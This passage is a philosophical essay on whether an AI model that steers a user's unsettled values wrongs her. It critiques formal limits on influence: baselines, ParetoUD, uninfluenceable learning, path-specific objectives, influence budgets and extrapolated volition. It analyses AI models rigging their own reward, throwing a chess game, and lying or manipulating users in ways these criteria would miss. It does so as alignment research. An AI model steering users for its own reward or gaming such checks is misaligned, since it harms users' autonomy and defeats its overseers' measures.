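The method also requires things that Mara doesn't have. Her present self has no scores that rank the two lives, and Pettigrew accepts that people often have not set the weights before they decide. If only her later selves count, the comparison is again between a 9 and a 6 on scales that nobody knows how to align. According to the Encyclopedia, Paul raises a similar doubt about comparisons between selves, and objects that the method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people.

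One could instead let the earlier self refuse to recognise the later one. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist, due to inherit a fortune, who told his wife to regard him as no longer existing if he ever lost his ideals. That request depends on already having ideals, so Mara's twin could make a similar one about public work, but Mara could not.

### Whose purposes settled the question

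If Mara's own verdict cannot settle the matter, the objection may be to what the assistant did. Republican theories of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit did much to revive, treat freedom as the absence of domination. A person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power over her choices, even if he never uses it, as with a slave whose master is kind. On this view, the problem is that a company had the power to decide how Mara would live, and it would be just as serious if the company had chosen public work for her.

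This explains why steering seems different from a week of rain that keeps her indoors with her games. The rain may have the same effect, but it serves nobody's purposes. The objection is also narrower than Elster's complaint about outside sources, which also applies to conformity that nobody arranged.

Parents and teachers deliberately settle open questions for children, and few people consider all of that domination. A republican can reply that parents' and teachers' power is subject to some control. Courts can intervene, other adults offer different examples, and the child grows up and can argue back. Mara would need comparable protection against the assistant. The assistant's good behaviour would not be enough, because a system that could steer her but refrained would still be in the kind master's position.

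The objection is less clear when an assistant learned to steer in training and nobody intended it. It would be odd to say that the company's purposes had settled Mara's question, though the company would still have the power to discover the steering and change the system. Someone who thinks unintended steering is just as bad probably objects to something other than the influence of the company's purposes.

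### A conflict of interest

The assistant is scored on how satisfied Mara is, and it also influences what will satisfy her. A builder would have a similar conflict of interest if he advised a client on what to build and earned a bonus for meeting the specification. Even if his advice were good, the client could not rely on it, because he would have a reason to recommend whatever was easiest for him. People usually deal with such conflicts by requiring the adviser to disclose them or step aside.

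This objection applies whether the assistant steers Mara towards the life it can serve more easily or towards the one that earns its maker a subscription. It also applies to unintended steering, because a reward can distort advice without anyone planning it. But it does not cover an assistant that pushes Mara towards the school board only because its designer admires civic duty. In that case the designer has still decided for her, though he gains nothing from her choice.

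A conflict of interest may also push people towards extremes. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, studies what happens when someone maximises a simplified measure of what matters. In his example there are two goods, with amounts x and y that cannot fall below zero, and resources limit them so that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The true value of a state is x + y. Someone who starts with 3 of each has a total of 6. If she then maximises x alone, her total falls to about 4.25, all of it x.

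Now let x be Mara's enjoyment and y her usefulness to others. Neth's sum counts the two equally, but Mara has not settled how much each should count relative to the other. If enjoyment counted more than about 2.4 times as much as usefulness, going from 3 of each to enjoyment alone would be an improvement. So we cannot conclude from the model that an assistant that maximised her enjoyment had made her worse off overall.

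It does show, more narrowly, that getting the last bit of one good can mean giving up a lot of another. If the assistant stopped at 4.2 units of enjoyment instead of 4.25, there would be room for about 0.7 units of usefulness. That would be a good exchange unless enjoyment counted more than 14 times as much as usefulness. The figures are invented, but such trade-offs are common. Mara might give up very little enjoyment by spending one afternoon a week on the flood committee, but an assistant that gets credit only for her enjoyment would get no credit for suggesting it. Mara wants to be useful, so she could reasonably complain about this even though she has never settled how much usefulness matters.

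### Lost options

Steering might also be wrong because it closes off lives that a person could have led. Keeping both public work and a private life available to Mara is at least as good as keeping only one, however her values settle, because she will need the one she comes to prefer to be available. An assistant can keep both available without knowing which she will prefer.

Steering, however, changes what she wants and may leave her options as they were. The school board could still have a vacancy that no longer interests her. Over time she may lose that option in practice, as other people fill the seats and her contacts in the town move away. But the same happens after any choice, including one she makes entirely by herself, so a rule against losing options would keep her from ever deciding.

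Ullmann-Margalit identifies a subtler loss in drifting into a life without deciding on it. After a big decision, the option a person turned down keeps what she calls a "shadow presence" in that person's account of her life, and the person may judge how her life has gone by comparing it with that option. Someone who drifted never saw herself turning anything down. If Mara drifts into the private life, she may lose both public work and the knowledge that she passed it up.

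For some big decisions, Ullmann-Margalit suggests taking smaller, reversible steps, such as spending a term at a foreign university before accepting a permanent post there. Mara could join the flood committee for a month. But people also drift through small, reversible steps, and each evening of games is reversible too. Trying something out differs from drifting in that the person knows the steps may add up to a big decision. An assistant that could see Mara's steps adding up in this way would have to tell her.

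### Worse by an objective standard

If ten years of games are an objectively worse way to live, as a moral realist might hold, Mara has a complaint even if she is content. But her complaint is about where the assistant led her rather than the steering itself. If public work really is better, this objection is no reason for the assistant not to steer her into it, and is perhaps a reason to do so. A critic who opposes steering in both directions also needs one of the other objections.

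Someone who denies that there are correct values cannot use this objection. In an online exchange about AI alignment, one participant said that society's values will evolve and that people have preferences about how they evolve. Another replied that this assumes there are no correct values to discover. Mathematicians' beliefs evolve too, but many mathematicians would say they want their beliefs to be true.

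The critic thought that talk of preferences made the problem look too easy, because an AI could follow people's wishes about how their values should change without helping them find out what is really valuable. The critic also thought it made failure sound too mild. If people have true values, a future built around the wrong ones could be a terrible loss, whereas if they only have preferences about how their values change, even a future that goes against those preferences is built around values that are still theirs.

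The two participants also disagreed about priorities. The first thought that working on value change was perhaps a tenth as cost-effective as working on AI that tries to do what people want, and said that most people don't care about preventing their values from drifting. The critic considered the two risks comparable, and asked whether not caring about drift meant that people lost nothing by it.

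If Mara has no preference about how her values change, steering seems to leave her no worse off on the first participant's description. On the critic's description it could leave her much worse off, but only if one of the two lives really is better. Someone who denies that there are correct values can still condemn the steering by values that they and others hold, as they would condemn the bribed matchmaker. They can object to the company's power or its conflict of interest. But they can say that Mara has ended up with the wrong life only as a report of their own values.

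### The same answer for a million people

The assistant that advises the retired woman may also advise a million people in her position. If unrelated accidents settled the question for each of them, with equal chances either way, about 500,000 would take up public work, and chance would rarely move that total by more than 1,000. If the assistant raised the probability of the private life from 50% to 51%, about 10,000 fewer people would take up public work, although nobody could detect such a small push in their own life. If it raised the probability to 70%, as in the earlier example, about 200,000 fewer would.

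Much of the harm would fall on other people, including some who had never used the assistant, because their towns would have empty seats on the school board. Each user could still pass the satisfaction test, which is applied to one user at a time. Users would also lose evidence about how to live. Mara can compare different ways of being retired if the people in her town live in many different ways. If the assistant has steered nearly everyone into the private life, nearly everyone will recommend it, just as the vampires recommend becoming a vampire. And if one life is objectively better, many separate influences will lead some people to the worse one, while a single system could lead almost everyone there.

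Ullmann-Margalit noticed in *Big Decisions* that choices rare in one person's life, such as marrying, are common across a population. Institutions can therefore encourage people to choose one option over another, for instance by leading more young lawyers into legal aid than into corporate work. Schools, churches and broadcasters have long influenced whole populations, but much of their influence is public, so people can notice it and argue about it. An AI assistant could have the same effect through a million private conversations that each look harmless.

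Uniform influence is not always bad. If a million users had no settled view on cruelty to animals and an assistant led them to oppose it, many people would be pleased. Variety would not remove every objection either. If the assistant tossed a coin for each user and steered her by the result, about half would again take up public work, but the assistant would still have chosen each user's way of life for her.

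### What each answer would require of an AI

An assistant could meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, it could have no financial stake in Mara's choice but still have unchecked power over it.

| View of steering | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong with it | The AI respects settled values and satisfies whatever preferences people come to have. |
| It lets someone else's purposes decide | The AI leaves open questions to the person's own reasons, and people outside the company can check and limit its power to influence her. |
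| It involves a conflict of interest | The AI earns no reward for satisfying preferences it helped to create. Failing that, it discloses its stake or leaves the question to an adviser who has none. |
| It costs people options | The AI favours steps that a person can reverse, and warns her when small steps are adding up to a big decision. |
| It can make people objectively worse off | The AI finds out which lives are better and avoids leading people to worse ones. It may steer them towards better ones unless something else forbids it. |
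| It gives very many people the same answer | Someone measures the AI's combined effect on all its users, including effects too small to find in any one conversation. |

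## Limiting influence by comparison with a baseline

The simplest way to limit steering is to restrict how far an AI may move people's preferences from a baseline, which is how those preferences would otherwise have developed. Carroll and colleagues define the baseline using an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the AI does nothing at every step. A person's preferences may still change under this policy, and each way they could change has some probability. On this definition, an AI influences the person if its own policy alters those probabilities.

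The definition covers both a good maths lesson and a confidence trick, so it needs a further rule about which influence to forbid. Carroll and colleagues examine several such rules.

### Judging by the preferences people would have had

One rule scores the AI's actions by the preferences the person would have had without it. The AI maximises the expected value of

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

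At each step t, the formula takes every evaluative state θ the person could have been in by then without the AI, and weights each state's score by that state's probability. Preferences that only the AI could have produced get no weight.

The baseline comparison works fairly well for Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob starts out ordinary, he would stay that way without the AI, so over three steps converting him scores −300 and leaving him alone scores 30. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, he would recover after one step without the AI, so his converted preferences count only for that step. The AI's best plan is then to show him one more conspiracy theory and stop, which scores 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. An AI that optimized for his initial preferences would instead keep him a conspiracy theorist.

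Mara's case is harder because her baseline is a lottery. As before, suppose that if the assistant serves her without steering her, she is equally likely to come to want public work, which she would then score 6, or the private life, which she would then score 9. Suppose also that she would give a 2 to the life she did not come to want.

| Preferences used to judge | Public work | Private life | Even chance of each |
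|---|---|---|---|
| Those of a Mara who wants public work | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Those of a Mara who wants the private life | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Average of the two | 4 | 5.5 | 4.75 |

The rule uses the bottom row, so the assistant still steers her to the private life. Not steering her scored 7.5 in the earlier arithmetic because each possible Mara judged only the life she had come to want, whereas this formula averages over the preferences she might have had, regardless of which ones she actually has. As before, the result depends on arbitrary units. If the designer doubled the scores in the top row, the assistant would steer her to public work instead.

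The rule works badly for Derek too. Without the AI he would go on wanting to be a poet, so an AI following the rule pushes him into a life he will hate. Carroll and colleagues add that the rule keeps the AI from helping people reach better preferences than they would have reached by themselves.

### Forbidding any departure

A stricter rule requires the AI to leave the course of a person's preferences as it was:

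P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

Here ξ^θ is the whole sequence of her evaluative states. Among the policies that meet this condition, the AI picks the one that best satisfies her preferences at each moment.

Under this rule, the AI leaves Bob alone, whether or not he is already a conspiracy theorist. Mara's assistant can't steer her by changing her odds. It must keep them even and then serve the life she comes to want, for an expected score of 7.5. But the rule also stops Diana's trainer from nudging her, even though she is glad of the trainer once she is energised. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues tried, inaction was the only optimal policy under this rule.

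The rule also has a loophole, because it compares probabilities rather than what happens to a particular person. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* illustrates this with chess. A coin toss decides whether an AI plays white and earns a reward if white wins, or plays black and earns a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the AI can swap the two rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, but the AI will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, suppose a neighbour's remark would have settled Mara's question and was equally likely to favour either life. If an assistant always reversed the remark's effect, her odds would stay even, but the assistant would change the outcome every time.

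### Requiring every possible self to agree

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal allows influence if nobody the person could become would object to it. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to θ, and Θ contains every evaluative state that some policy of the AI could produce. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy scores higher by some of her possible preferences and at least as high by all the rest. They call the combined rule ParetoUD.

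Carroll and colleagues' criterion is the strict reading of "no violation", in which a policy must be approved under every completion of a person's values, except that it compares each policy only with inaction. Inaction therefore always passes, whereas the original strict reading ruled out even leaving Mara alone.

If we treat serving Mara without steering her as inaction, the table shows that steering her either way fails. Steering her to the private life scores 2 instead of 4 by the preferences of a Mara who wants public work, and steering her to public work scores 2 instead of 5.5 by the other set. But suppose the assistant persuades the town to pay her bus fares, which makes public work one point better by both sets of preferences and leaves her odds even. The scores in the last column rise to 4.5 and 6, so this help passes.

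By Bob's ordinary preferences, showing him a conspiracy theory is 110 points worse than leaving him alone at that step. That is enough for a veto, so inaction is the only policy that passes. Diana's scores are the same, so her trainer must also do nothing. Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend inaction often in real settings. Carroll and colleagues accept that it may, and suggest that if no useful action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

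Oddly, the rule requires a more persuasive AI to satisfy more possible selves, including some that nobody would become without it, because Θ includes every evaluative state the AI could produce. An AI able to turn people into fanatics could not give ordinary help that those possible fanatics would reject.

The other problem concerns people who would be worse off alone. The unanimity test protects Mara from steering because she would do reasonably well by herself. But Taylor is torn between cooking and teaching, and either career would be better than staying stuck. Talking Taylor into either one therefore passes the test, so the AI may choose the career that earns its maker more.

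### Goals the AI cannot influence

Another approach changes the AI's goal, rather than restricting its actions, so that the AI gains nothing by changing people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* explains the idea with the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine.

If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother even if doing so costs a point under either goal, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. The paper calls such a learning process "riggable". If both parents would give the same answer, asking only reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. Formally, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

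P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where R is a possible reward function, h is everything the AI has done and observed, and μ is a possible environment. The AI's actions can give it evidence about which environment it is in, but they can't change which goal goes with each environment.

A simulation showed how an AI can rig its goal by not asking what the goal should be. Both parents would have said "doctor", but an agent that had asked neither gave doctor and banker a weight of one half each. It learned to avoid the parents and collect the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9. Under the goal it would have learned by asking, the result was worth −0.1. An assistant that expects Mara to say "public work" has a similar reason not to raise the subject.

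Designers can make any such process uninfluenceable by basing it on a counterfactual. In the paper's example, designers tell an AI to maximise whatever reward someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the AI on. The AI can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there. Mara's assistant could likewise aim for whatever she would have come to prefer without it, and it would then no longer gain by changing her mind.

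Comparison with a baseline might still serve a person badly. If a neighbour's remark would have led her to public work without the assistant, the assistant must promote public work, even if she now wants a private life for reasons unconnected with the assistant. A process that people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the method also requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, which is awkward for anyone whose values are still forming.

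### Giving no credit for changing people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises this approach and treats uninfluenceable learning as a special case. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be delicate in this sense. The proposed method removes the AI's incentive to control such beliefs, instead of trying to specify which ones are good.

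The AI scores an action a by the total reward it would bring if the delicate part of the world, Z, had developed as it would under some default action ā:

score(a) = U(a, Z_ā)

In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent could push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and collects the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, finds that it earns nothing, and takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent will take the short path.

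In Mara's case, this is better than the envelope. The assistant gets no credit for talking her into the private life, which removes much of the conflict of interest that made its advice suspect. If she comes to want that life by herself, the assistant can still help her enjoy it.

However, an AI can change people without having any incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed this drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

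Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand many different influences. They also consider a user who would be radicalised by the content that interests him most. Unsettled values are probably among the least stable things an AI can affect. An assistant with no incentive to influence Mara's answer can still settle her question by which life it happens to describe first.

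### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran think it implausible that AI systems could avoid influencing preferences, so they propose a budget. It belongs to a framework they call Constructive Alignment, in which an AI maximises an estimate of a person's well-being subject to five constraints. Besides limiting influence, the AI must avoid setting her short-term wants against her deeper values, act in ways she will later endorse, avoid worsening factual errors that shape her preferences, and keep her options open when her preferences are uncertain. (They call these constraints "meta-preferences", although they are rules for the system and not a person's preferences about her own preferences.)

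The budget compares the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. At each time t, it measures the distance d between the preferences expected under each:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

The sum of these distances over all steps must not exceed a total B, and no single distance may exceed a cap δ_max.

Suppose we measure Mara's preference by her probability of choosing the private life, which stays at 0.5 under the baseline. The assistant raises it by 0.02 a year for ten years. The yearly distances from the baseline run from 0.02 to 0.20 and add up to 1.1. If each year's distance is capped at 0.15 and the budget for their sum is 1, the assistant exceeds the cap in the eighth year and the budget in the tenth.

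Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but their formula limits how far preferences are from the baseline at any moment. With the same numbers, the assistant could move Mara by 0.15 in one conversation and keep her there for six years, using only 0.9 of its budget. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to the change in that distance from one step to the next.

A budget for one person also does little to limit effects on a population. Raising the chance of the private life by one percentage point for each of a million users would lead about 10,000 more of them to live it, but would use only 0.1 of each person's budget over ten years.

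The budget measures how much change the AI causes, regardless of the method. An honest conversation that changes Mara's mind uses as much of the budget as a trick with the same effect. The constraint on factual errors would rule out a lie, but it wouldn't rule out describing the games more vividly than the assistant described the school board.

### Information, teaching and therapy

Max Harms, who works on AI that people can reliably correct and shut down, ran into the same problem when he tried to define manipulation formally in 2024. His solution was to penalise the AI for changing a person's values at all, whether through good counsel or manipulation. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes this as a stopgap. Harms's score multiplies the power the AI gives a person by the similarity between two probability distributions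 over her values, one if the AI acts and one if it does nothing. The similarity is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

Harms himself called this a bad choice. It would discourage an AI from helping people revise their values in ways they would welcome on reflection, even by talking about the history of philosophy. He also worried that an AI might brainwash someone into unlearning what it had taught her, to return her values to the baseline. He said he knew of no better formalism.

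He also considered comparing her values with what they would be if the AI froze for only a moment. An AI could then help her resist other people's manipulation, because protecting her would no longer count as a long departure from the baseline. But a baseline that resets every minute would seem to let the AI steer her values in very small steps.

Byrnes thinks Harms understates the problem, because even plain true information can change what a person wants. He later conceded that this might be an overstatement. If Mara's twin learns that the flood committee meets at six in the morning, she may no longer want to join it, though she values public work as much as ever. A rule that measured values rather than preferences about particular options could ignore the change.

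Comparison with a baseline is less helpful when a person's values are unsettled, because learning about the options may be how they settle them. For example, a shopper might come to care more about quality after learning only that the prices are similar. An AI that had to keep her priorities as they would otherwise have been might have to withhold the prices.

Teaching and therapy are a more direct challenge, since their purpose is often to change people. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Removing the AI's interest in the result may not be an improvement. Byrnes argues that an AI can't explain something new and unintuitive unless it cares whether the listener understands it. A good tutor notices confusion and plans how to clear it up, and because beliefs and desires are entangled, the tutor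 is also partly planning what the pupil will want.

### Choosing the baseline

To allow for teaching, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system's influence with a human tutor's instead of with doing nothing. The system is then allowed to change a pupil about as much as a tutor would. But a history tutor who teaches love of country and one who teaches suspicion of it would set different baselines, and someone has to choose between them. Farquhar and colleagues similarly recommend that designers use a default policy they trust as the baseline, if they can simulate it. Choosing that policy requires a view about what kinds of influence deserve trust.

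In the simulation with the two parents, this choice determined which answer was correct. The designers' default policy sent the agent to the mother, so her answer became the correct one. The father's answer would have been correct if the default had sent the agent to him.

Even "without the AI" can mean several things. Mara might have had no assistant, or she might have used a rival company's. If most of her neighbours take advice from the same assistant she does, the remark that would have settled her question may also have come from it. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to define in practice, and say that designers should be more cautious about influence in those cases.

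Suppose that without the assistant, a rival's chatbot would have flattered Mara into choosing the private life. That outcome is her baseline, so an assistant that protected her from the flattery would count as influencing her. A rule that forbids any departure from the baseline might even require the assistant to flatter her itself.

There is still some reason to respect the baseline when it consists of accidents, since accidents serve nobody's purposes. That reason does not apply if other people's purposes have already shaped the baseline.

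Some baselines are also bad. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparison with no intervention is not enough when a person's existing course would continue addiction, discrimination or violence, and that preserving the person's agency may require the AI to intervene. Left alone, a gambler may want to gamble more each year. An AI that judged its actions by the preferences he would have had without it would help him place his bets, and one that had to avoid any departure from those preferences could not help him stop. Byrnes mentions a different baseline that might avoid this problem, namely what the person would eventually work out for himself with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection.

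## Respecting the process of reflection

A gambler who wants to bet more every year might want to stop if he thought about it carefully. So perhaps an AI should be free to change what people want, but only in ways that good reflection would produce or approve. An assistant could then talk the gambler out of his habit even though his desire to bet was growing, and it could teach history without having its influence measured against a human tutor's.

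A limit of this kind needs an idealisation, a procedure such as full information or long reflection that is supposed to show what a person really values. It may do that for the gambler, but Mara, by stipulation, has no hidden ranking to find. If long reflection led her to prefer one of her two lives, it would have formed that preference, and defenders of the limit would have to explain why reflection is a better way to form it than the assistant's influence.

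### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) made the best-known proposal of this sort in AI, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his introductory example, Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to all of humanity. A superintelligent AI would work out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed.

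Yudkowsky has terms for what can go wrong. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when he would turn down a banana if you gave him one but complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to him as he is now. He would readily agree with a short-distance volition, need a long education to see the point of a medium-distance one, and find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

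Mara's answer has a wide spread and little muddle. When an extrapolation has a wide spread, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. He also wants it to trust warnings more than instructions. If our distant future selves would probably hugely value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't encourage us to fill our lives with it, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecake we have. An assistant that followed these rules might warn Mara against a life that many of her extrapolated selves regretted, but it would need much stronger evidence to push her into a particular life.

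Spread differs slightly from indeterminacy because it covers answers that are random, answers that are too hard to compute, and answers that exist but are unknown to the AI. If an AI gave each of Mara's lives a 50% chance, her question might be open, or the AI might have failed to predict a settled preference. Waiting is sensible in both cases, which is an advantage of the rule.

But an assistant in conversation can't wait. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that extrapolates from a model of the person's mind, without having to talk to her. Mara has asked the assistant a question, and any reply may affect what she comes to want, even one telling her to decide for herself. If the assistant is to influence her only in the ways good reflection would, someone has to specify what good reflection is.

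### Which reflection counts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that, for anyone who denies that there are moral facts, ethical reflection is almost unconstrained, guided only by consistency and by where a person happens to start. He considers three ways to identify the right procedure for reflection and finds problems with all of them.

One could specify the reflection process without consulting the person's attitudes. The natural way is to ask what the person would value if fully informed. This works well for a man who dotes on a puppy that is really an unconscious robot, since he would stop worrying about its happiness if he knew. But people usually also want reflection to settle conflicts between things they care about for their own sake. Mara already has the relevant facts, and if the facts people know now can't settle such conflicts, it is unclear why a complete set would.

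David Enoch made a related argument in 2005. We trust someone who can see a good clock to tell us the time because she is likely to get it right. But if something is valuable for a person just because her idealised self wants it, there is no independent fact for that self to get right, and we need some other reason for wanting it to be calm and well informed. Carlsmith raises a similar question about why philosophers fit principles to their intuitions, as one fits a curve to data. This makes sense if the intuitions are evidence of a moral truth, but it is less clear why we should do it if they are not.

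Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that becoming fully informed would change someone's character, which makes it hard to see why her new opinions should have authority over the person she used to be. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no one could understand every life they might lead from a single viewpoint, since living some of those lives involves not knowing about the alternatives. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to create intricate patterns of light and can say only that they are a bit like happiness. He can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

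Instead of full information, one could use whatever procedure the person herself favours, but she may be undecided about that too. The method also gives her opinions about procedure an authority that her other attitudes lack. Suppose a woman wants her colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Both are desires, and we need an argument for why the wish should win because it is about the other desire. The method also implies that she can never favour the wrong procedure. Yet if Mara's way of reflecting told her to stop caring about usefulness altogether, she might reasonably start to doubt that way of reflecting.

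The remaining option is to use the procedure she would favour after idealisation, but this is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. Requiring that she would endorse the procedure after going through it doesn't help much, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could be very glad of the brainwashing.

Yudkowsky avoids circularity by starting from the person as she is and asking what she would count as wisdom if she knew more and thought faster. He then puts the same question to that wiser self, and repeats. But someone still has to choose the first step and decide when to stop. Carlsmith asks why ten copies of a person should think for a thousand years, and not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

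These choices would matter much less if every reasonable procedure led to the same values. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He notes that Yudkowsky expects there to be many consistent sets of goals that an AI could reach by reflecting, because reality corrects false beliefs but not goals. Humans also have many conflicting motives. People start out more like one another than like an AI, but that alone doesn't show that they would all reach the same values, or that one person would reach the same values however she reflected.

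### Persuasion that contains no mistake

An altruist learns that a certain novel turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. If she reads it, she too will become an egoist, and she will think the novel enlightened her. It seems that her idealised self must read the novel to be fully informed, but she might well regard that as brainwashing.

In another of Carlsmith's examples, a machine gives people such bliss that they come to see time in it as the highest good. It affects the brain's reward system in the same way as travel, good food and love, only more strongly. Someone who now cares more about other things could call the change an addiction or a discovery. If no independent truth about value exists, it is hard to say what would make one description correct. A milder version of the problem arises with Mara's assistant. A month of games made to her taste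 could both give her a fair trial of the private life and make her want it.

One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked for any content. If an orator could have convinced his audience of anything, his success doesn't show that his message had merit. If Mara leans towards whichever life she hears about first, someone could steer her towards either one by describing it first, so the test counts against that method.

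The test also counts against attachments that few people would want to give up. Mara would probably have grown fond of any town after forty years there, and that fondness may be part of why the school board matters to her. But the test doesn't rule out the novel, because it is the novel's content that makes people egoists. An assistant would also pass if it found the one true story about retirement that would win Mara over to the private life.

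### Two arguments in two orders

Even if we allow only true premises and good reasoning, the order in which a person hears the arguments could affect what she ends up valuing.

Mara hears two arguments. The flood argument is that her neighbours could lose their homes if nobody runs the committee. The years argument is that she has spent four decades doing what other people needed and may have only ten healthy years left. Both are sound, in that everything in them is true and each gives her a real reason based on something she already values.

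Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to usefulness, and 1 − w the weight she gives to enjoyment. She prefers public work if w is above 0.5 and the private life if it is below. At first w is not settled, and she could accept any value from 0.3 to 0.7. The first argument she hears moves her to one end of that range. Her mind is then partly made up, so the other argument moves her back by only 0.1.

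| Order | w after the first argument | w after the second | Life she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, then years | 0.7 | 0.6 | Public work |
| Years, then flood | 0.3 | 0.4 | Private life |

Either way she has heard the same arguments and made no mistake. Going over them again need not help. If she keeps alternating between them, and each hearing has half the effect of the one before, the flood-first Mara ends up at

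0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.05 − … ≈ 0.63

and the years-first Mara at about 0.37. More reflection makes each of them more settled without bringing them together.

The example assumes that the first argument Mara hears weakens the second. If the flood argument always added 0.2 and the years argument always took away 0.1, she would reach 0.6 in either order. Real people sometimes show the order effect, as the students pricing unpleasant noises did, but that is weak evidence about how order affects long reflection on a way of life.

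Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He thinks humanity's future might depend on a bird chirping outside the programmers' window, and he is content with any of several futures, as long as it is a nice place to live. In Mara's case, that attitude makes the steering argument plausible again. Both of her lives are good ones, and an assistant that puts the years argument first leads her to a preference that sound reflection could have produced. If the limit requires only that *some* good reflection would lead to the result, the assistant is allowed to steer her.

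### Conclusions reached in every order

A stricter limit would count only the conclusions that a person reaches whatever order she hears the arguments in. Yudkowsky's proposal has a similar feature. In a remark quoted on Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he explains that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree, not that all their wishes must agree. He says that where there are several possible endpoints, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose among them.

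Whichever argument she hears first, Mara prefers either life to her old office job and cares whether her neighbours lose their homes. The assistant may rely on these conclusions. Her preference between the two lives changes with the order, so the assistant may not treat either as what she really wants. That leaves open the question reflection was supposed to settle. It also leaves the assistant without guidance on how to talk to her, since it has to present one argument first or mention neither.

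The repair also depends on which orders and conditions count. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders, and a person can hear them rested or exhausted, alone or among friends. If all of these count, few conclusions will survive, because some exhausting sequence might shake even Mara's dislike of the office. If only sensible ones count, somebody has to decide which those are. Yudkowsky is wary of searching for a procedure that gives agreement. He would let designers vary how far the AI extrapolates and try one alternative order for the steps of the calculation, but if people's wishes still don't cohere, he thinks the attempt should fail rather than force an answer.

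A later account of his proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, discusses what to do for a person whose preferences are circular. She prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could work out what she would ask for once she understood this. If her answer varied wildly depending on how it was explained to her, Arbital suggests that the AI could fall back on the topping she would pick from all three or the one she would enjoy most, or it could let her choose and make sure that none of them is poisonous.

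Any of these fallbacks would do for pizza, but they give different answers for Mara. Going by enjoyment probably favours the private life, while her pick between the two lives may depend on which she hears about first. Letting her choose is the most attractive fallback, but we can't justify it by saying that reflection favours it, because the fallbacks are for cases where reflection gives no stable answer.

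### Approval before and after

Rather than predict what reflection would produce, one could ask the person whether she approves of what happened. Kanwal and Tran propose such a rule, which they call reflective endorsement:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, including what the AI did, and θ_T is the person's preference state at the end, time T. D measures how dissatisfied she is with τ, judged by her preferences in θ_T. It is high if she would then prefer that events had differed in some readily available way. The designer chooses ε, the amount of dissatisfaction to tolerate.

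Suppose D is the gap between Mara's scores for the life she has and the best life she could have had. As before, a Mara who wants the private life gives it 9 and public work 2, while a Mara who wants public work gives it 6 and the private life 2. If the assistant steers her to either life, D is 0. D is also 0 if the assistant talks her twin out of a firm preference for public work. But if the assistant keeps the twin at home by lying about the flood committee, and the twin still wants public work, D is 6 − 2 = 4. So the rule can detect a lie that leaves her values unchanged, but not influence that succeeds in changing them. The lying assistant could even bring D back to 0 by then changing her mind.

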